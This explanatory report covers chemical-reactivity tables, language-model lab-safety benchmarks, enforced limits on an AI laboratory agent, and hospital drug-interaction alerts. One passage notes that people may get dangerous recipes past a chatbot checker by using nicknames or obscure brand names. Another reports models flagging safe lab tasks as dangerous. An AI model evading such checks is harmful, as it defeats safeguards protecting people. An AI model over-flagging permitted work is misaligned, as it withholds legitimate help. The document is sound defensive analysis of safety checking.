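The finished table listed at least one hazard for 540 pairs of groups, or roughly 60% of the 903 if these are all pairs of different groups. Johnson and Farr found citations for at least one hazard in 297 of these pairs, or 55%. They documented 90% of the hazards for ethers but only 19% for organometallics, which vary so much that they were hard to generalize about. For some other groups, such as isocyanates, they found plenty about toxicity but few reports of accidents.

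They kept the older, undocumented warnings unless the literature gave them a compelling reason to remove one. They argue that many are intuitive or match other compatibility tables. Matching other tables is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the tables they cite is the EPA chart that the Worksheet was developed from, so an error made in 1980 could appear in both.

Johnson and Farr also found that earlier versions had classified some compounds wrongly or questionably, and they changed the groups of 22 compounds. That is less than 0.4% of the database, but they re-researched only 4 to 10 representatives of each of 43 groups, which would be between 172 and 430 compounds. If most of the 22 were among these, the error rate in the compounds they studied was roughly 5% to 13%, and there may be many more mistakes among the rest.

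### Two reactions condemn a pair of groups

The Worksheet raises many false alarms by design. Johnson and Farr write that a few documented reactions, usually two, are enough to declare a hazard between two groups. If 6,000 substances were spread evenly over 43 groups, each group would have about 140 members, and two bad reactions between a pair of groups would produce a warning for all of the roughly 19,500 combinations of their members. NOAA itself writes in its datasheet for strong oxidizing agents, a group of 174 substances, that their reactivity with organic compounds "varies greatly" from one compound to another.

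This is a reasonable rule for deciding where to store drums of chemicals, because a missed hazard could destroy the building, while a false alarm may only waste some shelf space. But Quigley, Simmons and colleagues (2005) argue in *Use and Misuse of Chemical Reactivity Spreadsheets*, a critique written under a US Department of Energy contract, that identifying hazards that aren't there can be as bad as missing real ones. It wastes time and money, and it can lead people to replace a safe procedure with a more dangerous one.

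Quigley and colleagues give the example of hydrochloric acid with calcium hydroxide. The NOAA tool warned of fire, although the mixture contains nothing that could burn. The warning puzzled them because they thought the tool assessed specific chemicals. It looks up groups of chemicals, so the warning was probably based on other members of the same groups. Their misunderstanding supports their main complaint that users couldn't tell what assumptions a warning was based on.

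Johnson and Farr accept much of this criticism. They say that version 2.0 "will still have a high false-positive rate", but that users can now read the cited reactions and decide whether they apply. An entry might describe a violent reaction between one acid and one oxidizer. A chemist who plans to store a different acid can then judge whether it is similar enough to worry about.

Citations help a chemist dismiss irrelevant warnings, but 243 of the 540 pairs had no citations. Citations also don't reduce the number of warnings, and dismissing the irrelevant ones still takes time and training. Johnson and Farr advise against using the Worksheet as the only source of safety data for an industrial process, and suggest checking ambiguous warnings through further reading, modelling or experiment.

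Another remedy is to divide the groups more finely. Version 3.0 added 17 groups and version 4.0 added four, both times to separate chemicals whose different structures create different hazards. With 6,000 substances spread evenly over 68 groups, each pair of groups would cover about 7,800 combinations instead of 19,500, so one bad reaction would rule out fewer safe mixtures. But chemists have to find evidence for 2,278 pairs of groups instead of 903. With one substance per group, the table would be back to 18 million entries.

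### What the table misses

A catalyst can make two otherwise compatible chemicals react, and the Worksheet doesn't predict such reactions. It also can't predict what three chemicals do together. Quigley and colleagues describe three chemicals that can form a powerful explosive when mixed. When the tool checked them two at a time, it warned of heat and gas. A worker who saw those warnings might conclude that venting the container would be enough, but a vent would not prevent the explosion.

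One reaction can also make a new substance that then reacts with something else. Johnson and Farr explain that the program can't follow such a chain because it doesn't reliably predict what a reaction produces. The released version lists possible gases for many mixtures, but that list is not enough to work out the next reaction.

The table doesn't cover heat or pressure either. Rowan University's *Chemical Compatibility for Waste Accumulation Guideline* (2022) gives narrower limits for CAMEO Chemicals than Johnson and Farr used. It says the predictions are for two chemicals in about equal amounts, with no impurities that act as catalysts, thoroughly mixed at normal atmospheric pressure and between 24 and 49 °C, which is well below the temperature of a pan on a hot stove.

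Dilution mostly causes false alarms. Concentrated sulfuric acid reacts strongly with water but diluted acid doesn't, and the tool may warn about it anyway. Water can also cause the tool to miss hazards. Shortly after releasing version 2.0, NOAA discovered that 188 records described products containing a lot of water, such as solutions and explosives kept wet for safety, and that its assessments had ignored the water. It corrected them in March 2009.

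The warning can be incomplete even for a listed pair of ordinary chemicals. Quigley and colleagues found that for one pair of acids the tool predicted only heat, although mixing them also releases a highly toxic gas. A checker that blocked mixtures predicted to release toxic gas but allowed those predicted to heat mildly would have let this one through.

Finally, most chemicals aren't in the database. Quigley and colleagues put the number of known chemicals at about twelve million, and the database's 6,000 are 0.05% of that. The coverage is better than this figure suggests, because NOAA chose common industrial chemicals and most people will never handle the rest. Users can create a record for a missing chemical or choose a reactive group for it, but both options require someone who knows the chemistry.

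### Two versions of the tool

The Worksheet and CAMEO Chemicals now have separate managers. NOAA's *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet Transitioned to Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS)* (2016) announced that CCPS would take over the Worksheet from version 4.0. By then it was popular in industry. *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility* reports that people had downloaded the third version more than 200,000 times in three years. AIChE's release history, last updated in 2024, lists version 4.0.3 from June 2019 as the most recent. That update dealt with operating systems and the handling of users' data, not chemistry.

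NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals* lists the current version of the database as 3.1.0. Updates have sometimes been slow here too. An archived copy of EPA's *CAMEO Chemicals Software* shows that in January 2021 the version available for computers still dated from July 2018. Slow updates matter less for this table than for a list of drugs, since the chemistry of bleach doesn't change. But the products on sale can change, and so can what chemists know about the hazards.

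Errors in the table can survive for a long time, even with so many users. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2* reports that 17 chemicals were grouped with the mild reducing agents when they belonged with the strong ones, so the program had failed to predict some known hazards. Reducing agents give up electrons and oxidizing agents take them, so strong examples of each can explode together. Putting a chemical in the wrong group can hide its hazards with every member of another group, and the group of strong oxidizing agents alone has 174 members. After someone reported the problem, the team reviewed the hazard predictions for all combinations of groups and rechecked the gases listed for 456 of them. It also fixed a bug that made the program predict hazards for chemicals mixed with themselves.

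### If a program reads the warnings

In defending the table, Johnson and Farr always assume a reader who knows some chemistry. A checker on a chatbot's output would have no such reader, so it would have to decide by itself which chemicals the text proposes to mix, how seriously to take the warning, and what to do if there is none.

Part of the lookup is easy to automate. In a Purdue University project, Venkatachalam, Bae and colleagues (2024) took CAMEO's reactive groups and reactivity alerts in machine-readable form from PubChem, a public chemical database. A program can use this data to find a substance's reactive groups, but it also needs the table of hazards for each pair of groups.

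Working out which chemicals a chatbot is telling someone to mix is harder. The person who uses the Worksheet enters the chemicals deliberately, but a chatbot's cleaning advice might recommend bleach for the bath and an ammonia spray for the windows, or mention both to warn against mixing them. A program that looked up every pair of chemicals in the text would flag the warning as well as a dangerous recipe. The word "bleach" is also ambiguous, since hair bleach usually contains hydrogen peroxide instead of sodium hypochlorite.

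The program must then decide what to block. Blocking every mixture with a listed hazard would be far too strict. One of the Worksheet's standard statements warns of a non-flammable, non-toxic gas that may build up pressure. That describes vinegar and baking soda, which children mix to make model volcanoes. A more sensible checker would use the type of hazard to decide, blocking mixtures predicted to explode or produce toxic gas but only telling the user not to seal the container if a mixture fizzes.

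False alarms would still be a problem, because most of the mixtures a chatbot suggests are probably harmless. If 2% were dangerous, and the checker caught 90% of those but flagged 20% of the safe ones, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Quigley and colleagues advise anyone using such a table to ask another person who knows chemistry, "Does this make sense?" A program can't consult someone about every flag while a user waits. A language model could read the citations and judge which ones apply, if it has learned enough about laboratory hazards, but it might dismiss a correct warning.

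The program also needs a rule for empty results, as a drug checker does. The EPA chart that the Worksheet is based on includes a warning that a blank cell doesn't necessarily mean a mixture is safe. The program should return "not evaluated" for any name it can't match, any substance in the group "Insufficient Information for Classification", and any recipe that mixes three chemicals or involves heating.

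Such a rule would also help against deliberate evasion. NOAA had little reason to plan for that, because people who report a spill want the tool to recognize the chemicals. But someone trying to get a dangerous recipe out of a chatbot can ask it to use nicknames or obscure brand names, which the lookup won't find. Blocking every answer that contains an unknown name would prevent this, but it would also block harmless advice about unlisted cleaning products.

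## Language models as judges of laboratory hazards

A reactivity table can't show whether a flask is cracked or a student is about to heat a sealed container. A language model might detect such hazards, because it can process the whole procedure and was probably trained on a lot of text about laboratory accidents. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking models to find the hazards in experiments.

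### The longest list wins

LabSafety Bench, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2026, has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o, one of the 19 models tested, answered 86.55% of the text questions correctly. No model scored above 70% on the scenarios, where models had to list the hazards themselves. The scenarios are closer to the work of a safety check, because a checker also has to identify hazards without four options to choose from.

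The cheaper GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT models at listing hazards by writing longer lists. When the developers fixed the number of hazards each model could list, GPT-4o-mini's lead disappeared.

The test rewards long lists because it scores only sensitivity, the share of the real hazards that a model finds. Suppose an experiment has ten hazards. One model lists eight items, of which six are real, and another lists 25 items, of which seven are real. The second model scores higher, 70% to 60%. But only 28% of its warnings are correct, compared with 75% for the first model, and a chemist would have to read 18 false alarms instead of two. A model that listed every known laboratory hazard for every experiment would get a perfect score. So even a high score can't show whether a model would raise few enough false alarms to be tolerable as a judge.

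The scores are also old. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that the journal received the paper in May 2025, so some of the models belong to "a previous era". Newer models still have trouble, though. The highest score on the 21 experiment safety items in *LabOPBench* (2026) was 50.8%, from GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored no more than 40.5% on these items but more than 85% on items about experiment notes, so the benchmark isn't uniformly hard. With only 21 items, each one is worth almost five percentage points, so the safety scores are too coarse to rank the models.

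### Counting false alarms in a robot's photographs

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) counted false alarms as well as misses. They put a robot with four cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and recorded 164 tasks. For each task, experts marked the unsafe factors in the scene and rated the danger from 0 to 3. The robot should stop and alert someone at level 2, which includes broken glassware and unsealed chemicals, and refuse the task at level 3.

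The table gives results for three of the 33 models and for people with relevant training. The last two columns convert precision and recall into rough counts for a set of scenes with ten unsafe factors.

| | Precision | Recall | Factors found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 33.1% | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.9% | 54.9% | 5 or 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 70.4% | 7 | 10 |
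| Humans | 89.6% | 84.8% | 8 or 9 | 1 |

More than half of GPT-5.2's warnings were wrong, although its recall was much higher than GPT-4o's and not far below the humans'. At least one of the human figures must be incorrect. Sun and colleagues report an 87.8% overlap between the humans' lists and the experts' lists, which is higher than the humans' reported recall, but by their definition the overlap can't exceed the recall. A small correction probably wouldn't matter, because the gap in precision is so large.

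GPT-5.2 found more hazards but was no better at judging how serious they were. It underrated 32.9% of the tasks at levels 2 and 3, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o and 5.5% for the humans. The difference between the two models is only three tasks out of about 70. Some of these errors are mild, because the robot would still stop if a level 3 task were rated level 2.

The models also often overestimated danger. Based on the published percentages, Claude 4 Sonnet rated about a third of the tasks at levels 0 and 1 as more dangerous than they were, and GPT-4o about a sixth. GPT-4o more often underestimated danger. Both models were about 69% accurate overall, so an operator who looked only at that number would miss this difference, which matters a good deal in a working laboratory.

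Both models handled extreme dangers much better than moderate ones. GPT-4o refused 88.1% of the level 3 tasks but stopped and raised an alert in only 42.9% of the level 2 tasks, compared with 83.3% and 53.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The wording alone may reveal the danger in a request involving toxic or explosive substances, but the model has to detect a cracked beaker from the picture. Sun and colleagues found that models tended to focus on opaque objects and overlook transparent glassware. A judge that reads written procedures would not have this difficulty, so LABSHIELD may understate models' knowledge of chemistry.

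### Reading safety documents can make answers worse

If a model doesn't know enough about hazards, an operator could give it a database to read. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Contextual Distraction* reports that when the developers of LabSafety Bench tried this with safety material from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the World Health Organization, most of the models became noticeably less accurate.

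The developers explain that correct passages can distract a model from details in the question. Suppose a student asks about cleaning a flask that held an organic solvent, and mentions in passing that there is a lit burner on the bench. A search might return three accurate pages on disposing of solvents, and the model might write a good answer about disposal that leaves out the burner. This explanation seems plausible, but a drop in accuracy could also mean that the search program picked poor passages. A better search would fix the poor passages but might not keep correct ones from distracting the model.

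Safety text in a prompt sometimes helps. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from their prompts, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did substantially worse on the safety tasks. Those rules were written for the test, whereas the retrieved passages came from general guidance. An operator who wants a model to follow a few rules is probably better off writing them into the prompt than relying on a search to find them.

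ChemCrow's tools did not consistently improve its performance on LabSafety Bench either. ChemCrow, which chemists introduced before the benchmark, is an agent, meaning a language model that can call other programs and use their results. Some of its tools plan chemical syntheses or search the literature. Others look up a substance's known hazards, check whether it is explosive and compare it with lists of controlled chemicals. One likely reason for the inconsistent gains is that the tools mostly deal with one substance at a time, while many laboratory accidents involve heat, pressure, equipment or a step done in the wrong order. The model also has to decide when to call a tool and how to interpret the result.

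### Advice and enforced rules

These results are about advice. They don't show that a database is useless for catching hazards, because a database can also be part of a rule that overrules the model. Let $q$ be a request, $d$ the entries that a program retrieves for it, and $M$ the model. With retrieved advice, the action that the system takes is

$$a = M(q, d),$$

and the model may ignore $d$, misread it or give it too much weight. With an enforced rule, the model proposes an action $a$ and a separate program computes $R(a)$, which is 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if it isn't. The system carries out $a$ only when $R(a) = 1$. A bad model will then propose more forbidden actions, but the system won't carry them out. The misses that remain come from the rule itself, or from matching.

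ChemCrow uses hazard information both as advice to the model and as a fixed rule. The model reads hazard summaries and works them into its answer. But if a substance is on one of the lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients, the software stops the work regardless of what the model would have written next.

Advice has an advantage over rules because a model can disregard a warning that doesn't apply, though it may also disregard a correct one. *Contextual Distraction* suggests that the model should answer first, then retrieve the documents and reconcile its answer with them. This would keep the documents from distracting the model from the question, but the model would still make the final decision. An operator who wants a firmer guarantee can let the model add stops but never remove them, and accept the extra false alarms.

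*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, an automated laboratory that enforces chemical compatibility as a rule. Before a robot does anything, the system simulates the planned run and checks it against constraints such as container capacity, maximum stirring speed and a table of incompatible chemicals. If the plan combines reagents that could react dangerously, the system rejects it, though this check depends on the table and can miss combinations that the table omits. *Safe-SDL* (2026), whose framework VERID draws on, explains that such checks are needed because an AI system can write a protocol that is correct in form but physically dangerous, for example when two of the chemicals produce a toxic by-product.

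### The Toronto laboratory agent

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested enforced limits on a real instrument at the University of Toronto, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them partly by mass. They wanted to know which oxidizing agent, at which dose, best converts *p*-toluidine into a compound related to dyes. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5 proposed the mixtures to test, chemists reviewed the proposal, and people pipetted the mixtures into 28 small wells on a plate. The AI agent then chose which well to measure next and interpreted the results. Each measurement used one injection of a tiny amount of liquid.

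Before the measurements began, the agent drafted limits on which wells it could measure, the method and volume for measuring them, and the number of injections it could use. A researcher approved the limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could work without asking. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

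The agent must submit a request because it can't send commands directly to the instrument. Software on the laboratory server checks that the researcher has enabled the agent, that the well is on the approved list and not already in the queue, that some of the injection budget remains, and that the method is the approved one. Another service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project. Finally, software on the computer next to the instrument checks that the method is on its own allowlist, that the queue has room, and that nobody else is using the machine. If any check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

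The agent made 465 calls to its software tools during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

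The most important refusal came before the researcher had enabled the agent, because without it the agent would have run the instrument without permission. The agent responded by posting the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. The other eleven refusals mostly prevented wasted measurements and traffic jams. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection budget, so those checks never refused a request. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the traffic checks work, but weaker evidence about the method and injection limits, which sound most like safety rules.

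### How the injection limit changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well, and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the researcher wrote the new limit directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval process. The software enforced the new limit from then on.

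This did no harm, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the old limit would have allowed. But the software could not tell an approved limit from one typed in later, which Liu and colleagues count as a limitation of their design. If people have to bypass an approval step to make an ordinary change of plan, they will probably bypass it again. A safer version would let the researcher propose an amendment and approve it in the same way as the original.

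The limit of 20 also excluded injections made outside the campaign. Twelve of these took place, eleven of them before the researcher approved the campaign, so the instrument ran 32 injections for the project.

### What such limits guarantee

Within an approved campaign, the agent can start at most $B$ measurements, where $B$ is the injection budget, and each must use a well in the approved set $W$ and the approved method $m$. This guarantee holds even if the agent misreads its results or comes across a web page with malicious instructions, but it depends on the software having no serious bugs and on nobody altering the record.

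Matching is easy here because the laboratory gave every well a label, such as E4, and the agent has to use it. A checker that reads ordinary language has much more trouble, because a substance may appear under a name missing from its list, such as a brand name for bleach. An operator in any field gets the same benefit if they can make a model choose from a list of labels instead of writing free text.

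The limits left the agent enough freedom to be useful. To test its choices, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas choosing at random would take 14.5 on average. With a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at the 21st injection, though this may have been chance because only one campaign had that budget. Random choice is also a weak baseline, and the team did not compare the agent with standard methods for planning experiments.

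The emergency stop is less well tested. It blocks new requests but lets an injection that has already started finish, and nobody used it during the campaign.

### The chemical danger that the limits miss

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The software checks that E4 is an approved well, but it doesn't assess whether its contents are dangerous. If a researcher had registered a well containing an explosive mixture, a request to measure it would have passed every check. In this experiment, the chemists who reviewed the design guarded against this danger. Each reaction was also tiny, with a total volume of 0.2 milliliters, or about four drops.

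Adding a table of incompatible chemicals, as VERID does, would not be a simple fix. *p*-Toluidine is an amine, one of a family of compounds related to ammonia, and the experiment mixed it with oxidizing agents, including bleach and potassium permanganate. A reactivity table would probably flag all 24 reaction wells. A rule that blocked every flagged pair would have prevented the whole experiment, and would prevent much other chemistry, since chemists often mix substances because they react. The rule would need to account for quantity and concentration, which NOAA's table doesn't, or a chemist would need to be able to override it.

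Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a second AI agent, built to assess chemical safety, could review an experiment before a researcher approves its limits. This would add a learned judge before the fixed rules, with the weaknesses that LabSafety Bench and LABSHIELD found in such judges, though a person would still make the final decision. Some chemical check will be more necessary if the team goes ahead with its next plan, to have the first agent choose a new mixture for an operator or a machine to prepare.

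## Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

Like the Toronto laboratory with its labelled wells, hospitals avoid much of the matching problem when they check prescriptions, because doctors who order drugs by computer pick them from a menu where each item has a code. Hospitals have run rule-based checkers on these orders for decades, so they are the best place to see how such checkers behave in daily use.

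### From published evidence to an alert

Most US hospitals buy a commercial drug database, such as Micromedex, Medi-Span, Multum or First DataBank. The publisher's editors read the evidence that two drugs interact, which may be a trial or a single case report, then decide whether to include the pair and how to grade it. Publishers use different grading scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland. MediQ has four risk categories, Lexi-Interact five and Pharmavista six, so the researchers first had to draw up a table of equivalent grades.

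Finally, the editors link each rule to drug codes, so that a rule about warfarin applies to every strength and brand.

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The checker looks up the new drug's code with the code of each drug the patient already takes. If it finds an entry, it compares the entry's grades with minimums that the hospital has chosen. Let $s$, $d$ and $m$ be the pair's grades for severity, documentation and management, with higher numbers for worse harm, better evidence and more urgent advice. The doctor sees an alert only if

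$$s \ge s_{\min}, \qquad d \ge d_{\min} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \ge m_{\min}.$$

The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. A few alerts are "hard stops", which the doctor can't override.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes these settings for Medi-Span. The product also checks for allergies, excessive doses, duplicate drugs, and drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, pregnancy or illnesses. Hospitals can adjust many of those checks too, for example by choosing how far a dose must exceed the recommended one before a warning appears.

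### Databases disagree about what is severe

*Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum. Together, the three databases listed 8.6 million different pairs of drug products. Only 5% appeared in all three, and 79% appeared in just one. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because one extra rule about two ingredients can add thousands of pairs, one for each combination of their strengths and forms.

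The databases differed much less on the most dangerous interactions. A US government office had published a reference list of highly significant interactions, and each database covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that this list would produce. But on the same prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A hospital that switched from First DataBank to Micromedex would therefore see almost six times as many alerts, with almost no improvement in coverage of the reference list.

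Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement on severity, but later comparisons are less reassuring. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) examined 107 pairs in three databases. Micromedex labeled 65 of them "major", Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. The advice differed less. Micromedex recommended avoiding or replacing a drug for 25 pairs, Lexicomp for 16 and Drugs.com for 14. A hospital that wants few alerts might do better to filter by this advice than by the severity label, but it would lose the warnings that call for a change of dose, which Micromedex gave for another 23 pairs.

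*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found an even wider gap. Stockley's, a British reference, classed 264 of 706 drug pairs as severe (37.4%), while MediQ classed 10 of 1,161 as severe (0.9%). Stockley's had no entry for three of MediQ's ten severe pairs, including cannabidiol with the antidepressant sertraline. So a hospital can't assume that the database with more severe warnings includes all of the other's.

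Interaction databases agree least where the evidence is thin. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (2026), a study of patients in Vietnam, identified 120 herb-drug pairs, 104 of which appeared in only one of four databases. Without an agreed list of real interactions, nobody can calculate a database's coverage exactly. The same problem affects anyone using a database to grade a language model's answers.

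### Most alerts end in an override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. More recent figures are near the top of this range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

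An override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the warning. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for overriding alerts were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). A doctor who keeps both drugs and orders extra blood tests has acted on the alert, provided someone does the tests.

Researchers usually check whether overrides were justified by having pharmacists or doctors compare the patient's chart with a set of criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues tabulated, reviewers judged anywhere from none to 84% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate, and both extremes come from intensive care units.

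Differences in criteria and sampling probably explain much of the variation in the share of overrides judged appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts, perhaps because the practices had already screened out many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Another study in the review by Poly and colleagues covered outpatients in the same three years and found almost the same override rate, about 60%, but its researchers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate.

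Reviewers can also look for actual harm. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, followed up 43 cases in which a clinician had overridden an alert about two drugs that patients should not receive together, and found no injuries. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 43 cases the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7%.

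### Alert fatigue

Doctors override many alerts largely because few of them matter. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those they reviewed.

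These figures allow a rough estimate of positive predictive value. Doctors accepted about 12 of every 100 alerts for the most severe interactions. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 3 of the other 88 also called for a change. So even if every accepted alert was correct, only about 15 in 100 were worth acting on.

Almost half of the alerts (49.8%) were for one combination, an anticoagulant tablet with an injected heparin. Doctors often switch patients from one to the other, and the software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so many of these patients were probably never taking both at once. If none of these alerts mattered, removing them would roughly double the positive predictive value, to about 29%. But some patients do receive both by mistake, so shortening the search period would be safer than deleting the rule.

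Too many alerts can make a checker less effective even if it flags more hazards. Suppose a checker flags 80% of dangerous orders and doctors act on 70% of those flags, so it stops 56% of dangerous orders. The hospital then adds thousands of minor interactions to the checker's rules. The checker now flags 90% of dangerous orders, but doctors are tired of the extra warnings and act on only half of those flags. It now stops 45% of dangerous orders.

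Override rates alone can't easily show that this happens. Wong and colleagues found that a commercial system produced far more alerts than the hospital's older one and clinicians overrode a larger share of them. The clinicians may have been fatigued, or they may have been right to dismiss the extra alerts as trivial. Alerts about kidney function are better evidence that doctors also dismiss warnings that matter. In the outpatient study with the 12% figure, doctors overrode 78% of these alerts too, and reviewers again judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate.

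### The Leapfrog test

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah designed a test to find out which dangerous orders produce no alert. The Leapfrog Group, which grades US hospitals on safety, now runs it. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its real ordering system, and a clinician places orders for them. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produce a correct warning or a block. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems warn about too many of them.

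*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals' average score on a safety test rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. More than a third of the dangerous test orders therefore still went through without a warning in 2018. Hospitals scored 85.6% that year on basic checks, such as those for allergies and interactions, but only 46.1% on advanced checks, which need more information about the patient. The number of hospitals taking the test also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the trend partly reflects who took part. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety test may also be better than average.

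Recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring in 2020. Leapfrog also dropped the allergy questions, on which hospitals had done very well. Dropping them would tend to lower the average, so the real improvement may be a little larger than it looks.

Leapfrog Group (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met its standard for computerized ordering in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. But a hospital can meet the standard even if its system misses 40% of common, serious prescribing errors, because the standard requires alerts for only 60% of them (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026).

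The databases are not the main cause of these misses. Co and colleagues ran one version of the test on Medi-Span with every alert switched on and compared the result with the average for hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018.

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span, every alert on | Average hospital using Medi-Span |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
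| Unsuitable for the patient's illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders tested | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could be fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

The researchers, some of whom work for Medi-Span's publisher, do not report how many false alarms the full version would raise. A hospital that switched on every alert would probably overwhelm its doctors with warnings. Still, the comparison shows that most of the missing alerts were available, but hospitals had switched them off or never got them working.

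Hospitals do better than the database on the route of administration because many of them don't rely on alerts for it. They remove dangerous options from the menu, which adds no alerts. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can kill if injected into the spinal fluid, so some hospitals use an allowlist that lets doctors order it only for injection into a vein.

The brand of ordering software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Scores vary widely even among hospitals with the same owner, ordering software and database. In 2024, they ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 such hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16. A hospital that buys a good checker evidently can't count on it to perform well once it has been set up on site.

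### Whether alerts prevent harm

A high test score is useful only if it goes with fewer injuries. Leung and colleagues studied this in 2013. Classen and colleagues report that study's result as four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every five-point increase in score, while Co and colleagues report it as a 43% relative reduction. Both could be right if about nine in every 100 admissions involved such an injury. But the relative figure can't hold across the whole scale. If it did, raising a score from 65% to 95%, or six five-point steps, would eliminate 97% of preventable drug injuries ($0.57^6 \approx 0.03$). It's more likely that hospitals with high scores have fewer injuries partly because they are also careful in other ways.

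Leapfrog cites studies in which computerized ordering reduced harm from prescribing errors by as much as 55%. That figure is for the whole ordering system, which eliminates illegible handwriting as well as issuing alerts.

The best trial evidence on interaction alerts comes from nine intensive care units in the Netherlands. Researchers switched the units, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that staff gave 12–14% fewer high-risk combinations in a trial of 9,887 patients. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations. Five of the units already used interaction alerts before the trial and four did not, so the overall result mixes the effects of removing unimportant alerts and introducing alerts for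 the first time. The main measure was the number of risky combinations, which reflects injuries only indirectly.

Stronger alerts change more prescriptions, but they can also delay treatment that patients need. In 2006 and 2007, the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole that was almost a hard stop. Clinicians who saw it dropped the order 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. A review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, which might be acceptable for a combination that often injures people but not for one that rarely does. A program that blocks a chatbot's answer outright works like a hard stop, because no doctor can overrule it.

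*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about two newer anticoagulants. Clinicians changed the prescription in 34.2% of 243 encounters, a high rate for alerts. More than half of the alerts concerned apixaban doses that were too low, an error that is easy to correct. Both groups received alerts and differed only in whether clinicians could refer the case to a pharmacist, so the trial can't show how many prescriptions clinicians would have corrected without an alert.

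### Shorter lists, severity tiers and patient data

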